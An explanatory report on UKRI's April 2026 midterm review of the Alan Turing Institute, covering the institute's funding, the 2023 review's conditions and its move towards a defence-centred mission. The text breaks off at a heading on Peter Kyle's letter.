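# The 2026 UKRI review of the Alan Turing Institute

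## The institute, its funder and the £100 million grant

On 2 April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most of the British government's research money, announced the outcome of a review of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. The review panel found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel wanted the institute to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The institute was two years into a five-year public grant of £100 million.

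### What the institute is

In a June 2013 letter, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, proposed that the government work with universities and industry on a national centre to research algorithms and apply data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the institute in the 2014 Budget, and it started work in 2015 at the British Library in London. At first its remit was only data science. It added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays and oversees the institute's grant. An independent panel carried out this five-yearly review for EPSRC in 2023.

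The institute is a charity, legally separate from government, and a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists six members: EPSRC, the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, and University College London. These five universities founded the institute with EPSRC under a joint venture agreement, which the members revised in February 2024. Eight more universities joined as partners in 2018 (Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton), but the report does not list them as members.

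The institute's charitable object is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. A charity may only do what furthers its object, so even a mission built around defence must serve that purpose.

The institute employed an average of 433 people in the year to March 2025. Of these, 144 worked in science and innovation, 175 supported that work, and the rest worked in operations, partnerships and the executive. Much of their work is applied research with outside partners. One team is building a weather-forecasting model called FastNet with the Met Office. Another builds "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer models that doctors might one day use to plan treatment. A third project, with the air traffic company NATS and the University of Exeter, aims to have an AI system control a section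 of airspace in live shadow trials, alongside human controllers. Researchers are also developing a security tool that shows what malicious software was built to do by imitating the control systems of power grids and water plants.

The institute also trains doctoral students through its Data Study Groups, where they work on problems from companies, charities and government. More than 1,000 people had taken part by the time of the 2023 review. In 2024–25 the institute gave £14.6 million, a quarter of its spending, in grants to other institutions. Exeter received the most, £1.9 million, followed by Oxford with £1.5 million. A good part of the institute's science therefore happens in universities, which is one reason people argue over what it adds to them.

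### From ministers to the institute

The institute receives public money from a government department through UKRI and EPSRC, but the right to give orders does not extend all the way to the institute.

Ministers' powers over UKRI come from the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. Under section 101, the Secretary of State can make grants to UKRI on any terms and conditions he or she considers appropriate. Under section 102, the Secretary of State can also give UKRI directions about how it allocates or spends those grants, and UKRI must comply.

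Section 103 of the Act, however, requires the Secretary of State to have regard to the Haldane principle when using these powers. Naomi Weir, writing for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, quoted Parliament's definition, which is that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. A decision about the purpose of a whole institute is not obviously a decision on an individual proposal, so the principle probably protects the institute less than it protects a professor applying for a grant.

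Section 102 also bars some directions, including those about particular research programmes or the criteria for appointing academic staff. *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do*, an article on the higher-education policy site Wonkhe, treats that bar as applying to Research England, a different part of UKRI from EPSRC. The article also concludes that a letter to UKRI from Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, was not a direction under section 102. UKRI has no statutory duty to obey such a letter, but it has strong reason to consider it carefully when the sender's department sets its budget.

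That department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government divided up its functions. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's profile page, *Chris McDonald MP*, lists UKRI as part of his brief as science minister. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, so the institute now has to show its alignment with national need while one department funds research and another is in charge of AI strategy.

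EPSRC is one of UKRI's seven research councils, so the money stays within UKRI until EPSRC grants it to the institute. EPSRC can attach conditions to its grant and withhold the money, but it does not run the charity. The institute's board members are its trustees, and they set its aims and strategy, approve its budget and recruit its chief executive. EPSRC is one of the institute's six company members, and EPSRC's executive director Kedar Pandya advises the board but is not a trustee.

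The panel that reviewed the institute for EPSRC in 2023 advised withholding further core funding until the institute had met four conditions or agreed a timetable for meeting them. One condition was a new constitution that would reduce the founding universities' control of the board. The institute had a revised constitution by February 2024, and EPSRC awarded the new grant that May.

The 2017 Act covers UKRI and gives ministers no comparable power to direct the institute. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted the institute to do more defence work and change its leadership in 2025, he wrote to its chair and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding in 2026.

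### Public money before 2024

The government set aside £42 million for the institute's first five years, and each of the five founding universities put in £5 million. Together that made £67 million, an average of £13.4 million a year. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, added £10 million over five years specifically for research on engineering uses of large datasets. The founding universities have since stopped contributing to core funding, although they remain members of the company.

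After the start-up period, the institute came to depend on one-year grants. In June 2021, EPSRC awarded it £10 million for 2021–22. The 2023 panel concluded that this had done harm because the institute could not plan ahead or build multi-year programmes without taking on significant risk.

The panel recommended a settlement of at least five years and at least £15 million a year, which it described as the current level. That figure appears to combine two awards in the Alan Turing Institute's 2023–24 accounts, a basic institute grant of £10 million from EPSRC and a £5 million award for environment and sustainability. The proposed minimum was therefore roughly a guarantee that EPSRC would keep paying what it already paid.

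### The terms of the £100 million grant

The government went further in the March 2024 Budget, when the Chancellor announced £100 million over five years, to be delivered through EPSRC. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, its announcement of the 2023 panel's findings, tied the investment to health, to environment and sustainability, and to defence and national security. These were the themes of Turing 2.0, the strategy the institute had published in March 2023. In 2026 UKRI's reviewers asked for a mission centred on security and defence, which was narrower than the grant's original purpose.

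The grant runs from April 2024 to March 2029. It started at £18 million in 2024–25 and rises by £1 million each year, to £22 million in 2028–29. That is an increase of about 5% a year, so the grant grows in real terms only while inflation stays below that rate. It averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum of £15 million, or £25 million more over five years. It also has to cover the rent on the institute's space in the British Library.

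EPSRC normally expects the recipient of a core grant to undergo a review midway through the award, and the institute's accounts record this requirement among the grant's terms. By the time UKRI announced the review's result, the first two years had accounted for £37 million of the scheduled funding, with £63 million still to come.

The institute's £20 million for 2026–27 is about 0.2% of UKRI's average annual allocation. The department allocated UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years from 2026–27, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

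### Core funding and the institute's other income

Core funding is public money that keeps the institute running, rather than money won for particular projects. The 2023 panel defined it as paying for the executive, the personnel, legal and IT functions, rent and other operating costs, along with some functions that support research. The panel also expected the institute to spend the money mainly on leading research in line with its strategy, bringing researchers together and responding to unplanned opportunities. The definition and the expectation are somewhat at odds, because money spent on offices and administration cannot be spent on research. The panel had trouble working out from the institute's documents how the institute had divided the money.

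In the accounts, the core grant counts as unrestricted income, which the trustees may spend at their discretion on the charity's general purposes. Most project grants and partner money are restricted, meaning the institute may use them only for what the funder specified. In 2024–25, for example, the drug company Roche paid £1 million for work on personalised healthcare, and the Gates Foundation paid £1.1 million for research on the security and privacy of national identity systems. Besides the core grant, EPSRC also gives restricted money for research fellowships and joint projects with companies.

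The latest accounts on the charity register cover the year to March 2025, the first year of the £100 million grant. Income came to £49.0 million, from these sources:

| Source of income, 2024–25 | £ million | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Core grant from EPSRC | 17.8 | 36% |
| Other grants from UKRI's councils and Innovate UK | 4.8 | 10% |
| Research partners and other research grants | 9.5 | 19% |
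| Turing Innovations Limited, the subsidiary that handles defence and security work | 14.4 | 29% |
| Other trading, investments and donations | 2.5 | 5% |

The core grant appears as £17.8 million because the institute repaid about £0.2 million of that year's £18 million. It is the largest single source of income, at 36%, but the institute depends on the state for much more than that. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows £24.2 million from government grants and £12.9 million from government contracts in the same year, together about three-quarters of all income.

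The institute's mix of income has also changed. Government contracts brought in £2.9 million in the year to March 2021, and that income more than quadrupled over the next four years. Government grants fell from £35.0 million in 2021–22 to £24.2 million in 2024–25, even though the core grant had grown by then. The £100 million gave the institute security but did not return its total grant income to the earlier level. Defence was already a large part of the business a year before the midterm review called for a mission built around it. The subsidiary's income in 2024–25 equalled about four-fifths of the core grant.

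The institute spent £58.1 million in 2024–25 and drew on its reserves to cover a £9.2 million deficit. Its policy is to keep at least £9.2 million in reserve, which it equates to six months of operating costs. That implies operating costs of about £18.4 million a year, close to what the core grant pays each year. The institute had £11.1 million in free reserves in March 2025, which on these figures would cover its basic running costs for about seven months if the core grant stopped and nothing replaced it.

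## What the 2026 midterm review found and asked for

UKRI announced the outcome of the midterm review on 2 April 2026, while the institute was changing leaders. Its last permanent chief executive, Jean Innes, had stepped down in 2025. According to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*, the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, left at about the same time as the announcement to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and George Williamson was due to start as chief executive in May. Williamson would therefore be largely responsible for responding to the review.

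### Who carried out the review

In its announcement, UKRI wrote that it had "conducted an independent midterm review" of the institute, and it credited the recommendations to a "panel". It did not name the panel's members, say who had chosen them or whether any of them worked for UKRI, or describe the documents and interviews they relied on. It also did not say who had commissioned the review, although the grant's terms suggest it was EPSRC, or UKRI acting on EPSRC's behalf.

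"Independent" most plainly means that the institute did not review itself. The panel members may also have been outside experts who reached their own conclusions, but UKRI did not say so in April 2026. In 2024, UKRI had attributed the previous review to "a panel of independent experts" and published the panel's report online.

The funder also had a large part in the earlier review. An EPSRC official was its senior responsible owner, the civil-service term for the person accountable for a project. But EPSRC (2024) kept the funder's response separate from the panel's findings. In a foreword, the official thanked the panel for a "fair and impartial report" and the institute's staff, UKRI's staff and other interviewees for talking to it. Readers could tell the panel's words from the funder's and had some idea of whom the panel had interviewed.

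For 2026 there is only UKRI's own summary, with no sign of a full report. In Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), Frances Jones reported on 30 November that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money. UKRI's April announcement does not contain the phrase "positive progress". Jones may have seen a fuller text of the April review, or the story may be about the follow-up assessment that UKRI had promised.

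Independence matters here because the funder had interests of its own. EPSRC both funds the institute and is one of its members. Charlotte Deane, UKRI's senior responsible owner for AI, spoke for UKRI about the review. *Alexander Agathanggelou*, a profile page on the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference site, listed her as executive chair of EPSRC in 2025. If she still held that post in April 2026, she presented the verdict while also leading the council that funds the institute.

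UKRI was also working with ministers who had already decided what the institute's mission should be. In a September 2025 answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister Lord Vallance said the government was "working closely with UKRI" and the institute on the Secretary of State's plan to shift the institute towards national security, defence and sovereign capability. Sovereign capability means being able to build and run technology without depending on foreign suppliers. About six months later, UKRI's review recommended much the same shift.

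The panel could well have reached that view by itself, since it is reasonable to see security work as something a national institute can do that a single university cannot. But without the panel's terms of reference, outsiders cannot tell whether it compared a defence mission with other missions or took it as the starting point.

### What the panel found

UKRI examined whether the institute was delivering "the focus, performance and strategic contribution expected of a national institute". It did not say whose expectations these were. The grant's stated purpose in 2024 covered health, the environment and defence, while UKRI's announcement referred to its AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework and to "national need". The choice of standard could decide the result, because an institute that had spread its work across all three themes would have served the grant's purpose but could still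 have failed a test of focus.

UKRI's account began with the favourable findings. The panel saw "strong foundations and clear evidence of scientific excellence". UKRI said the panel also recognised the importance of the institute's work, the strength of its people and partnerships, and the value that a strong national institute can provide to British research. The last point is cautious praise, because saying what a national institute "can" provide supports the idea of such an institute without quite endorsing the Turing. UKRI published no recommendation from the panel to close the institute, merge it with another body or move its work to universities.

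The review found overall that "strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The institute had to state a clear strategic purpose, strengthen its delivery and apply its work "more effectively in the national interest".

This verdict only partly matches UKRI's question, which was about focus, performance and strategic contribution. Strategic alignment covers focus and strategic contribution fairly well. The review gave no separate verdict on performance, unless the call to strengthen delivery counts as one, and the question as UKRI reported it did not mention value for money. The panel probably worked from a longer list of questions than the one sentence in the announcement.

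UKRI gave no examples, figures or comparisons for any of these findings, which leaves outsiders unable to check several things:

- Where the scientific excellence lies. If the panel found it mainly in weather forecasting or health, then moving money towards defence could weaken what the institute does best. If the panel found it in the defence programme, the same evidence would support the new mission.
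- How far short the institute fell. "Satisfactory" might be a grade on a fixed scale or just an ordinary adjective. A near miss and a serious failure would both fit the wording.
- What the panel compared the institute with when it judged value for money. It could have used the institute's own targets, similar institutes abroad, or what universities might have done with the same £37 million.
- Whether the panel was unanimous, and whether the institute disputed any of the facts.

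The verdict may be correct, and the panel may have had excellent evidence for it, but for now anyone relying on the findings has to trust UKRI's account of them.

### The five recommendations

UKRI listed five "key" recommendations, so the panel may have made others. Each is a line or less in the announcement, and their practical effects depend a good deal on how UKRI and the institute fill in the details.

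The panel wanted a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". In October 2025 the institute had still been planning work in defence, the environment and health. According to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025), the institute intended to build sovereign capability in forecasting weather, oceans and sea ice. A separate sustainability mission would aim to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. For defence, the institute had hired Blythe Crawford, a former commander of the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise its board on supporting the government's ambitions.

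With one mission, the trustees would have to rank all these projects by how well they serve it, instead of giving each theme its own goals. Forecasting would probably survive, because storms and floods threaten national resilience and armed forces need to know the weather. Cutting factory emissions is harder to justify on those grounds, and a digital model of a patient's heart is harder still. However, "at its core" leaves room for other work, though UKRI did not say how much. The institute evidently still plans to do basic research. Its October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offered a permanent post at up to £115,000 a year in its Fundamental Research directorate. The post also shows how broadly the mission can be interpreted, since research on British-built language models could count as both basic science and security.

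Transparent prioritisation and governance would require the institute to show how it decides what to start, continue and stop, probably through written criteria and a record of who applied them. Universities have a direct interest because they receive some of the institute's money. UKRI did not say whether the criteria should be open to universities and the public, or only to EPSRC.

The 2026 panel's complaint about governance was not new. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the 2023 panel had concluded that the governance structure was holding the institute back. The institute then revised its constitution. The 2026 panel may have thought that the revision did not go far enough, or it may have been worried about something else, such as how managers chose projects under the new rules. "Governance" could refer to either problem,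 and the two call for different remedies.

The panel called for "reinstating" external scientific advice and scrutiny, which suggests the panel believed the institute had once had them and lost them. UKRI did not say when or why this happened. Bringing them back would mean giving outside scientists a regular role in judging the institute's research, presumably with access to its plans as well as its finished papers. They could then tell the board that a project was weak before the institute had spent much on it.

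The first recommendation makes this one harder to carry out, because some defence and security research is secret and most academics do not have clearance to see it. The institute could recruit a smaller group of cleared advisers. It could also limit outside review to its open work, but then the defence and security research that the panel wanted at the centre of the institute would get the least scientific scrutiny.

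UKRI asked for "key stakeholders" to have closer contact with the institute and representation on its board, but did not name them. Given the institute's mission, the most likely candidates are the government departments and agencies that would use its security research. Universities and companies could also make a claim. Board representation would involve these groups in decisions about strategy and budgets early enough to change them.

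A seat on the board would not give stakeholders straightforward control, because a trustee must act in the interests of the charity, even if a ministry nominated them. A defence official on the board could explain what the armed forces need and vote for a programme to supply it, but could not use the board to carry out the ministry's instructions. The institute could also give some stakeholders a purely advisory role, like that of EPSRC's representative.

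The last recommendation was for a value for money framework, in which the institute and EPSRC would agree on how to judge what the public gets for the grant. They would need to settle which results count, how to measure them, and how much credit the institute can take for work it does with partners. EPSRC could then hold the institute to the agreed terms at later reviews. The framework would also give both sides firmer grounds in any dispute over withholding money.

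This recommendation came two years into the grant, so the institute and EPSRC had presumably not agreed on an adequate framework at the start. The panel therefore judged value for money unsatisfactory without a measure that both sides had accepted. Its judgement could still have been right, since an organisation can spend money badly without an agreed way of measuring value for money. But EPSRC shares responsibility for the gap because it set the terms of the grant.

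### UKRI's statement and the institute's position

UKRI said it would work with Williamson on a plan and "critical success factors", the results used to judge that plan, due by September 2026. An independent assessment would follow, but UKRI did not say who would carry it out. In its April announcement, UKRI attached no financial penalty to the recommendations. It did not mention the size of the grant or any plan to cut it and, unlike the 2023 panel, did not make core funding conditional.

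Deane's statement was firmer in tone. Deane recognised the institute's "value and potential" but called for "significant change" in "some areas", and said that UKRI had to be "prepared to make difficult changes" in the national interest as well as back new opportunities. UKRI also called for "bold investment in new capability" alongside better alignment of existing institutions. It did not say that new capability and existing institutions would compete for money, but they might, and a reader at the institute could reasonably have taken Deane's words as a warning about what would happen if the plan disappointed.

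The institute had agreed the previous summer to do more defence work, so UKRI's call for it was probably no surprise. Packer, in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, quoted the institute as saying it was "sharply aware of the need to remain coherent and focused". The institute added that it should do the kind of science that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Research Live reported that it had also launched an internal transformation programme shortly before UKRI announced the review. UKRI and the institute therefore already largely agreed on its direction. The other four recommendations, which covered how the institute makes decisions and accounts for its money, contained more that was new to it.

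### How the press reported the verdict

UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) put "unsatisfactory" in quotation marks in its headline, although UKRI had not used the word, and its opening sentence applied the word to the whole institute. UKRI's verdict covered strategic alignment and value for money, and UKRI also praised the science. UKRI's wording included "yet", which implies that the institute could still reach the standard, but the headline omitted it. Further down, the article gave the exact wording and the favourable findings.

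UKTN also described the proposed mission as "focused on" resilience, security and defence. The panel's phrase was "at its core". The difference is small, but "focused on" makes the mission sound more exclusive than the panel's wording requires, and would give a scientist working on climate or health more reason to worry.

Other coverage called the institute "underperforming" on strategy and value for money. This is closer to UKRI's meaning because it limits the criticism to those two subjects. But "underperforming" implies that the panel measured the institute against a target, and UKRI published none. Research Live kept "not yet satisfactory" in its headline. Digital Watch's *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform* also kept the phrase, but changed "strategic alignment" to alignment with "national priorities", which is probably what UKRI meant.

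Digital Watch also called it an "independent review by UK Research and Innovation", repeating UKRI's description without asking how a review by the funder could be independent. Press versions that sounded harsher than UKRI's announcement were easy to correct by comparing the two, but readers can't check the announcement against the panel's own words, which may have been harsher or kinder.

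## What the 2023 review had already asked for

The 2023 panel's report, which EPSRC published in full, already included much of what UKRI asked for in April 2026. But the two panels disagreed about the institute's purpose. The 2023 panel endorsed the three-theme strategy that the 2026 panel wanted to replace with a single mission.

### How the panel worked

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Two of its six other outside members, Patrick Baker and Veronica Bowman, worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. The others were Julia Black of the London School of Economics, Alistair Fitt, vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes University, Jonathan Legh-Smith of the industry group UK Quantum, and Sarah Sharples, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport. The panel had to judge how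 much power the founding universities held over the board, and none of these members represented those universities.

The panel had ties to the funder and to one of the institute's customers, Dstl. Jennings sat on EPSRC's Council, a group of mostly outside experts that advises the funder, until the month the panel finished. EPSRC's *Approved minutes of the Council meeting held virtually on 6 December 2023* (2023) record Jennings's last meeting, at which the Council asked for updates on the review. Dstl was paying for a defence AI research centre set up at the institute in January 2023, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC official accountable for the review, also advised the panel and later wrote the funder's reply. The panel criticised EPSRC as well as the institute, and these ties do not discredit its findings.

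The panel first met in May 2023 and finished its report in December. It read documents from the institute and interviewed more than 60 people, over 30 of whom worked for the institute, sat on its board or advised it. The rest included partners such as Roche and NATS, government officials, and the heads of AI research institutes in Norway and Spain. In September the panel gave its draft findings to the institute's chief executive and chair, before it had finished interviewing people from outside the institute.

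EPSRC asked the panel to assess the quality of the institute's work, its strategy, its leadership and what it added to research elsewhere. The terms of reference also covered value for money, including whether another kind of funding would work better. The panel found "clear value" in the institute's activities but gave no overall verdict on value for money, so there is no earlier rating to compare with the "not yet satisfactory" of 2026.

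UKRI's own auditors carried out two parallel checks. The governance auditors gave "moderate assurance", meaning that some improvements were necessary, but described the system as good. The panel was much harsher and wanted the governance structure to "change fundamentally". The auditors were probably checking whether the institute's controls worked, while the panel also considered whose interests those controls served.

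The second audit, of how the institute accounted for UKRI's money, gave only "limited assurance". Staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the auditors could not confirm that the hours charged to UKRI projects were the hours people had worked. The institute also had no method for calculating overheads and was charging a flat rate, which EPSRC had accepted as a stopgap. It recorded core spending when it paid rather than when it incurred the cost, following EPSRC's guidance. UKRI responded by checking the institute's final expenditure statements more closely before making the last payment on each project.

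### The panel's idea of a national institute

The government had given the institute the title of national institute, but the people the panel interviewed had different ideas of what that meant. The panel thought a full definition would need a wider discussion with government and researchers, so it settled on four attributes that a national institute in data science and AI should have.

It should bring together the best people in the field from across the country, not just from its established partners, and support useful work that it does not lead. It should also be independent of companies and other vested interests, and no single board member should have a veto.

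The third attribute was representing the UK abroad. The institute already had a strong reputation among foreign interviewees, but those in Britain were less confident that it could speak for the country. The panel wanted its international contacts to benefit more British universities and companies.

Finally, the review asked for the institute's role towards government to be clearly defined. It could advise ministers, carry out research commissioned by departments, or do both, but it should keep a clear register of interests. The panel left the choice of role to the government and the funders, and warned that a large advisory role would need a mandate from higher up and significant money beyond EPSRC's. Ministers gave the institute some direction in 2025, when Peter Kyle pressed for more defence work, but this did more to settle what it should work on than whether it should advise the government.

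A mission built around defence may also make independence harder. The 2023 panel noted that partners could bring competing priorities, and gave the example of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. Defence was one of the themes the panel endorsed, but it wanted the institute to consider such conflicts when choosing partners.

### Five areas of concern

The panel grouped its criticisms under governance, implementation of the strategy, relationships with the rest of the field, financial management and operational effectiveness.

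The 2023 review's main complaint about governance was that the founding universities still had too much control, including a veto for each board member, although they no longer paid towards core funding. The panel liked the vision of the Turing 2.0 strategy but could not tell from the institute's evidence what results to expect or which existing projects would stop. It also doubted that staff understood the strategy as well as the chief executive and chair did.

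Opinions of the institute as a partner varied widely. Some companies and overseas researchers called it a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. Some UK academics saw it as a rival for grants and contracts, or complained that its paperwork was complicated and that it was unclear how to get involved. Interviewees disagreed about whether a single university could have run some of the institute's programmes. The panel concluded that some, but not all, of the institute's research added to what universities did.

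The panel found it hard to trace core funding and had seen no financial projections for the next five years, even though the institute was about to change strategy.

The 2023 review's discussion of operational effectiveness was largely about the institute's role. Interviewees disagreed about how far it should do research itself and how far it should help others do it. Some government departments trusted its advice, while others found the institute too slow or poorly equipped for their needs. The institute could not settle all of this alone, so the panel asked EPSRC and the government to help set clear expectations.

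### Four conditions and a five-year settlement

The panel attached four conditions to future core funding:

- **Governance, by December 2024.** The institute had to produce a revised constitution, agreed by its trustees and EPSRC, with a written plan setting out the changes to governance and leadership. The new arrangements had to serve the whole country rather than preserve the founding universities' control.
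- **A clear strategy, by March 2024.** The institute had to explain what Turing 2.0 would achieve, give more detail on each theme and show how existing research would fit into it.
- **An implementation plan, by March 2024.** This had to include objectives, milestones and performance indicators, and to identify the activities that the institute would start, stop or change.
- **A five-year financial plan, by March 2024.** It had to cover all income and spending, including leverage, the outside money that the institute expected to attract on the strength of its core funding. EPSRC had to state any limits on how the institute could use the core grant, and to monitor performance against the plan.

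The panel was inconsistent about how strict these conditions were. In one passage it said the institute should meet them before any financial settlement, but in another it let EPSRC release money once there was a clear timeline for meeting them. It said the new constitution should "preferably" come before any additional core funding. Under the looser wording, EPSRC could pay while the institute was still finishing its plans.

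The 2023 review also made seven recommendations and suggested three actions, which ranked below its conditions. It recommended that EPSRC, the government and the institute jointly define the purpose of a national institute for AI and agree when the institute could compete for other public research money. Such an agreement might have eased the universities' complaint that the institute was a rival.

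The panel still supported five more years of core funding, provided the institute met the conditions and acted on the recommendations. According to Times Higher Education, Tony Blair and William Hague had recently recommended winding down the institute's functions because they thought it had not kept Britain at the forefront of AI. The panel, however, thought the institute could improve and had confidence in its chair, Doug Gurr, and its incoming chief executive, Jean Innes. It also supported all three themes of Turing 2.0 and expected their "tighter focus" to make the institute's work more useful.

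The panel held EPSRC responsible for some of the institute's problems. It called the single-year grants "detrimental" and addressed its recommendation on financial stability to EPSRC rather than the institute. It also advised EPSRC and UKRI to understand the consequences of the model on which they had set up the institute before using it again, there or elsewhere.

### The replies and the release of the money

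Innes and Pandya both accepted the conditions in replies that EPSRC added to the report in March 2024. Innes called governance the most crucial condition and wrote that the institute had already updated its constitution as EPSRC and the panel required, and that the board and executives were "actively" addressing the other conditions. Innes also wrote that the panel had recognised that the institute's research added to work elsewhere in the UK, but left out the panel's view that some programmes did not.

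Pandya wrote that EPSRC had a plan, had made some changes and was working on others. Pandya agreed that long-term funding was essential, but did not mention that EPSRC's one-year grants had been part of the problem.

UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* records that the Chancellor promised the money that same month. UKRI had not yet published the panel's report, and only one of the four conditions has a public record of completion by then. That condition was a revised constitution, which the institute adopted on 8 February 2024, ten months before the deadline. The new constitution gave the board the final say over who became a trustee and required at least as many independent trustees as trustees nominated by the members. The record for this condition is still incomplete, because the panel had also asked for a written assurance plan, which neither side appears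 to have published.

The strategy was not quite finished when EPSRC's Council met on 27 and 28 March, only days before the March deadline. The minutes (EPSRC, 2024) record that officials presented the review's recommendations and the actions taken in response. The officials confirmed that the institute's plans matched EPSRC's ambitions, "subject to final review of the ATI's strategy". The minutes do not cover the conditions one by one, and mention neither the implementation plan nor the financial plan. EPSRC may have approved both elsewhere, but the public record does not show it.

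The institute's accounts for 2023–24 date the award of the grant to April 2024, but the next year's accounts date it to May. On either date, EPSRC could have followed the looser version of the panel's advice and released the money against a timetable. When UKRI published the review in April, Pandya said EPSRC was still working with the institute to carry out the recommendations.

Research Live's *Reforms needed at The Alan Turing Institute, finds review* reported that the institute should make reforms "to retain its current funding levels". By then the government had promised more than that. EPSRC could still have withheld payments, but stopping a grant the Chancellor had announced would have been awkward, so the conditions had probably lost some of their force before the public read them.

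The institute later acted on them. In 2024–25 it reviewed over 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 that did not fit the new strategy. In the institute's report for that year, Innes linked these decisions to EPSRC's conditions and stressed that they were not a judgement on the quality of the work. The panel had wanted a plan identifying such projects by March 2024. The institute may have had a list by then, but it announced the decisions as part of its 2024–25 work.

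### What changed between the two reviews

The 2026 panel again asked for better governance, a clearer purpose and a firmer way to account for public money. The institute may not have met the 2023 conditions, it may have met them on paper without changing enough in practice, or the second panel may have applied a stricter standard. UKRI did not mention those conditions in its April 2026 announcement, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

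The recommendation to reinstate external scientific advice was new, but it addressed an older problem. In 2021–22 the institute's board had stood down its Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, intending to reconstitute it after launching the new strategy. The institute reported that this was still under review in March 2024. The governance auditors had pointed out in 2023 that the institute needed to work out how to get external strategic advice, but the panel did not make this a condition. The February 2024 reforms ended a second advisory group, the Research and Innovation Advisory Committee. The institute's next annual report listed neither group, which probably explains why UKRI used the word "reinstating".

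Both panels wanted the institute to focus, but they disagreed about how narrowly. The 2023 panel had asked for a programme plan for each of the three themes, and the institute recruited directors and cut projects to fit those themes. Two years later, the second panel wanted a single mission instead. Following the first panel's advice closely would have meant spending much of the time between the reviews building health and environment programmes that the second panel's advice put in doubt.

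| Asked for in 2023 | Asked for in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New governance structure, by December 2024 | Stronger, transparent governance and prioritisation | Recurred, with more attention to how the institute chooses its work |
| Clear strategy for three themes, by March 2024 | Single mission centred on resilience, security and defence | Call for clarity recurred; support for three equal themes reversed |
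| Implementation plan with performance indicators, by March 2024 | Plan with critical success factors, by September 2026 (UKRI's follow-up) | Recurred |
| Five-year financial plan, by March 2024 | Value for money framework agreed with EPSRC | Partly new: from planning and tracking money to judging what it achieves |
| Partnership plan (a recommendation, not a condition) | Closer contact with key stakeholders, including seats on the board | Recurred in a stronger form |
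| No condition on scientific advice | External scientific advice and scrutiny reinstated | New, though auditors had raised external strategic advice in 2023 |

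## The change of mission to resilience, security and defence

The institute began narrowing its work well before UKRI's panel recommended a single mission in April 2026. From 2023 it planned its research around the three themes the earlier panel had endorsed, and it later cut projects that did not fit them. In 2025 a minister pressed it to put defence ahead of the other two themes, and it agreed in part.

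### Three themes and far fewer projects

*Turing 2.0*, the Alan Turing Institute's strategy of March 2023, gave equal standing to three areas, which were health, defence and security, and the environment and sustainability. The institute argued that it could bring together people and data for problems in these areas that no single university could handle. Its two goals outside research were to train people in data science and AI, and to inform public debate by advising policymakers, companies and civil society.

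Defence was already well represented among the institute's partners. Its eight strategic partners included the British defence and security agencies, counted as one, and DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation.

Moving to fewer projects meant cutting jobs as well as research. In October 2024 the institute opened a redundancy consultation affecting about 140 of its 440 staff. It reviewed its research before its operational teams, so the cuts continued into 2025. *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (Civil Society, August 2025) cited Guardian reports that the institute had recently told about 50 employees their jobs were at risk. Both figures count jobs at risk, and fewer people may have left.

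Early reports of the research cuts differed widely. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* quoted a news report from spring 2025 that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 initiatives. In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward 22 of 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. That would leave 82 projects, close to the 78 that the institute later reported as closed, spun out or completed. The estimate of almost a quarter probably left out projects that were due to finish anyway. If so, most of the 78 finished as planned, and the institute chose not to follow them with similar work.

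Girolami gave his figure about three months before Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote the letter that some coverage credited with the closures. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, for example, reported that the letter had led to a transformation, "with 78 projects taken off its books". The Alan Turing Institute's annual report places the decisions in the year to March 2025, also before the letter. The trustees, who approved the report in December 2025, had some interest in presenting the cuts as their own idea, but Girolami's April interview supports their account.

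A spokesperson told The Stack in August 2025 that the institute would reinvest in its new priorities as old projects ended. There was probably little to reinvest at first, because the trustees expected a fall in grant income to offset the savings in the short term, presumably because grants had funded many of the old projects. They forecast a later return to surplus, which would free money for new research.

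### Peter Kyle's letter

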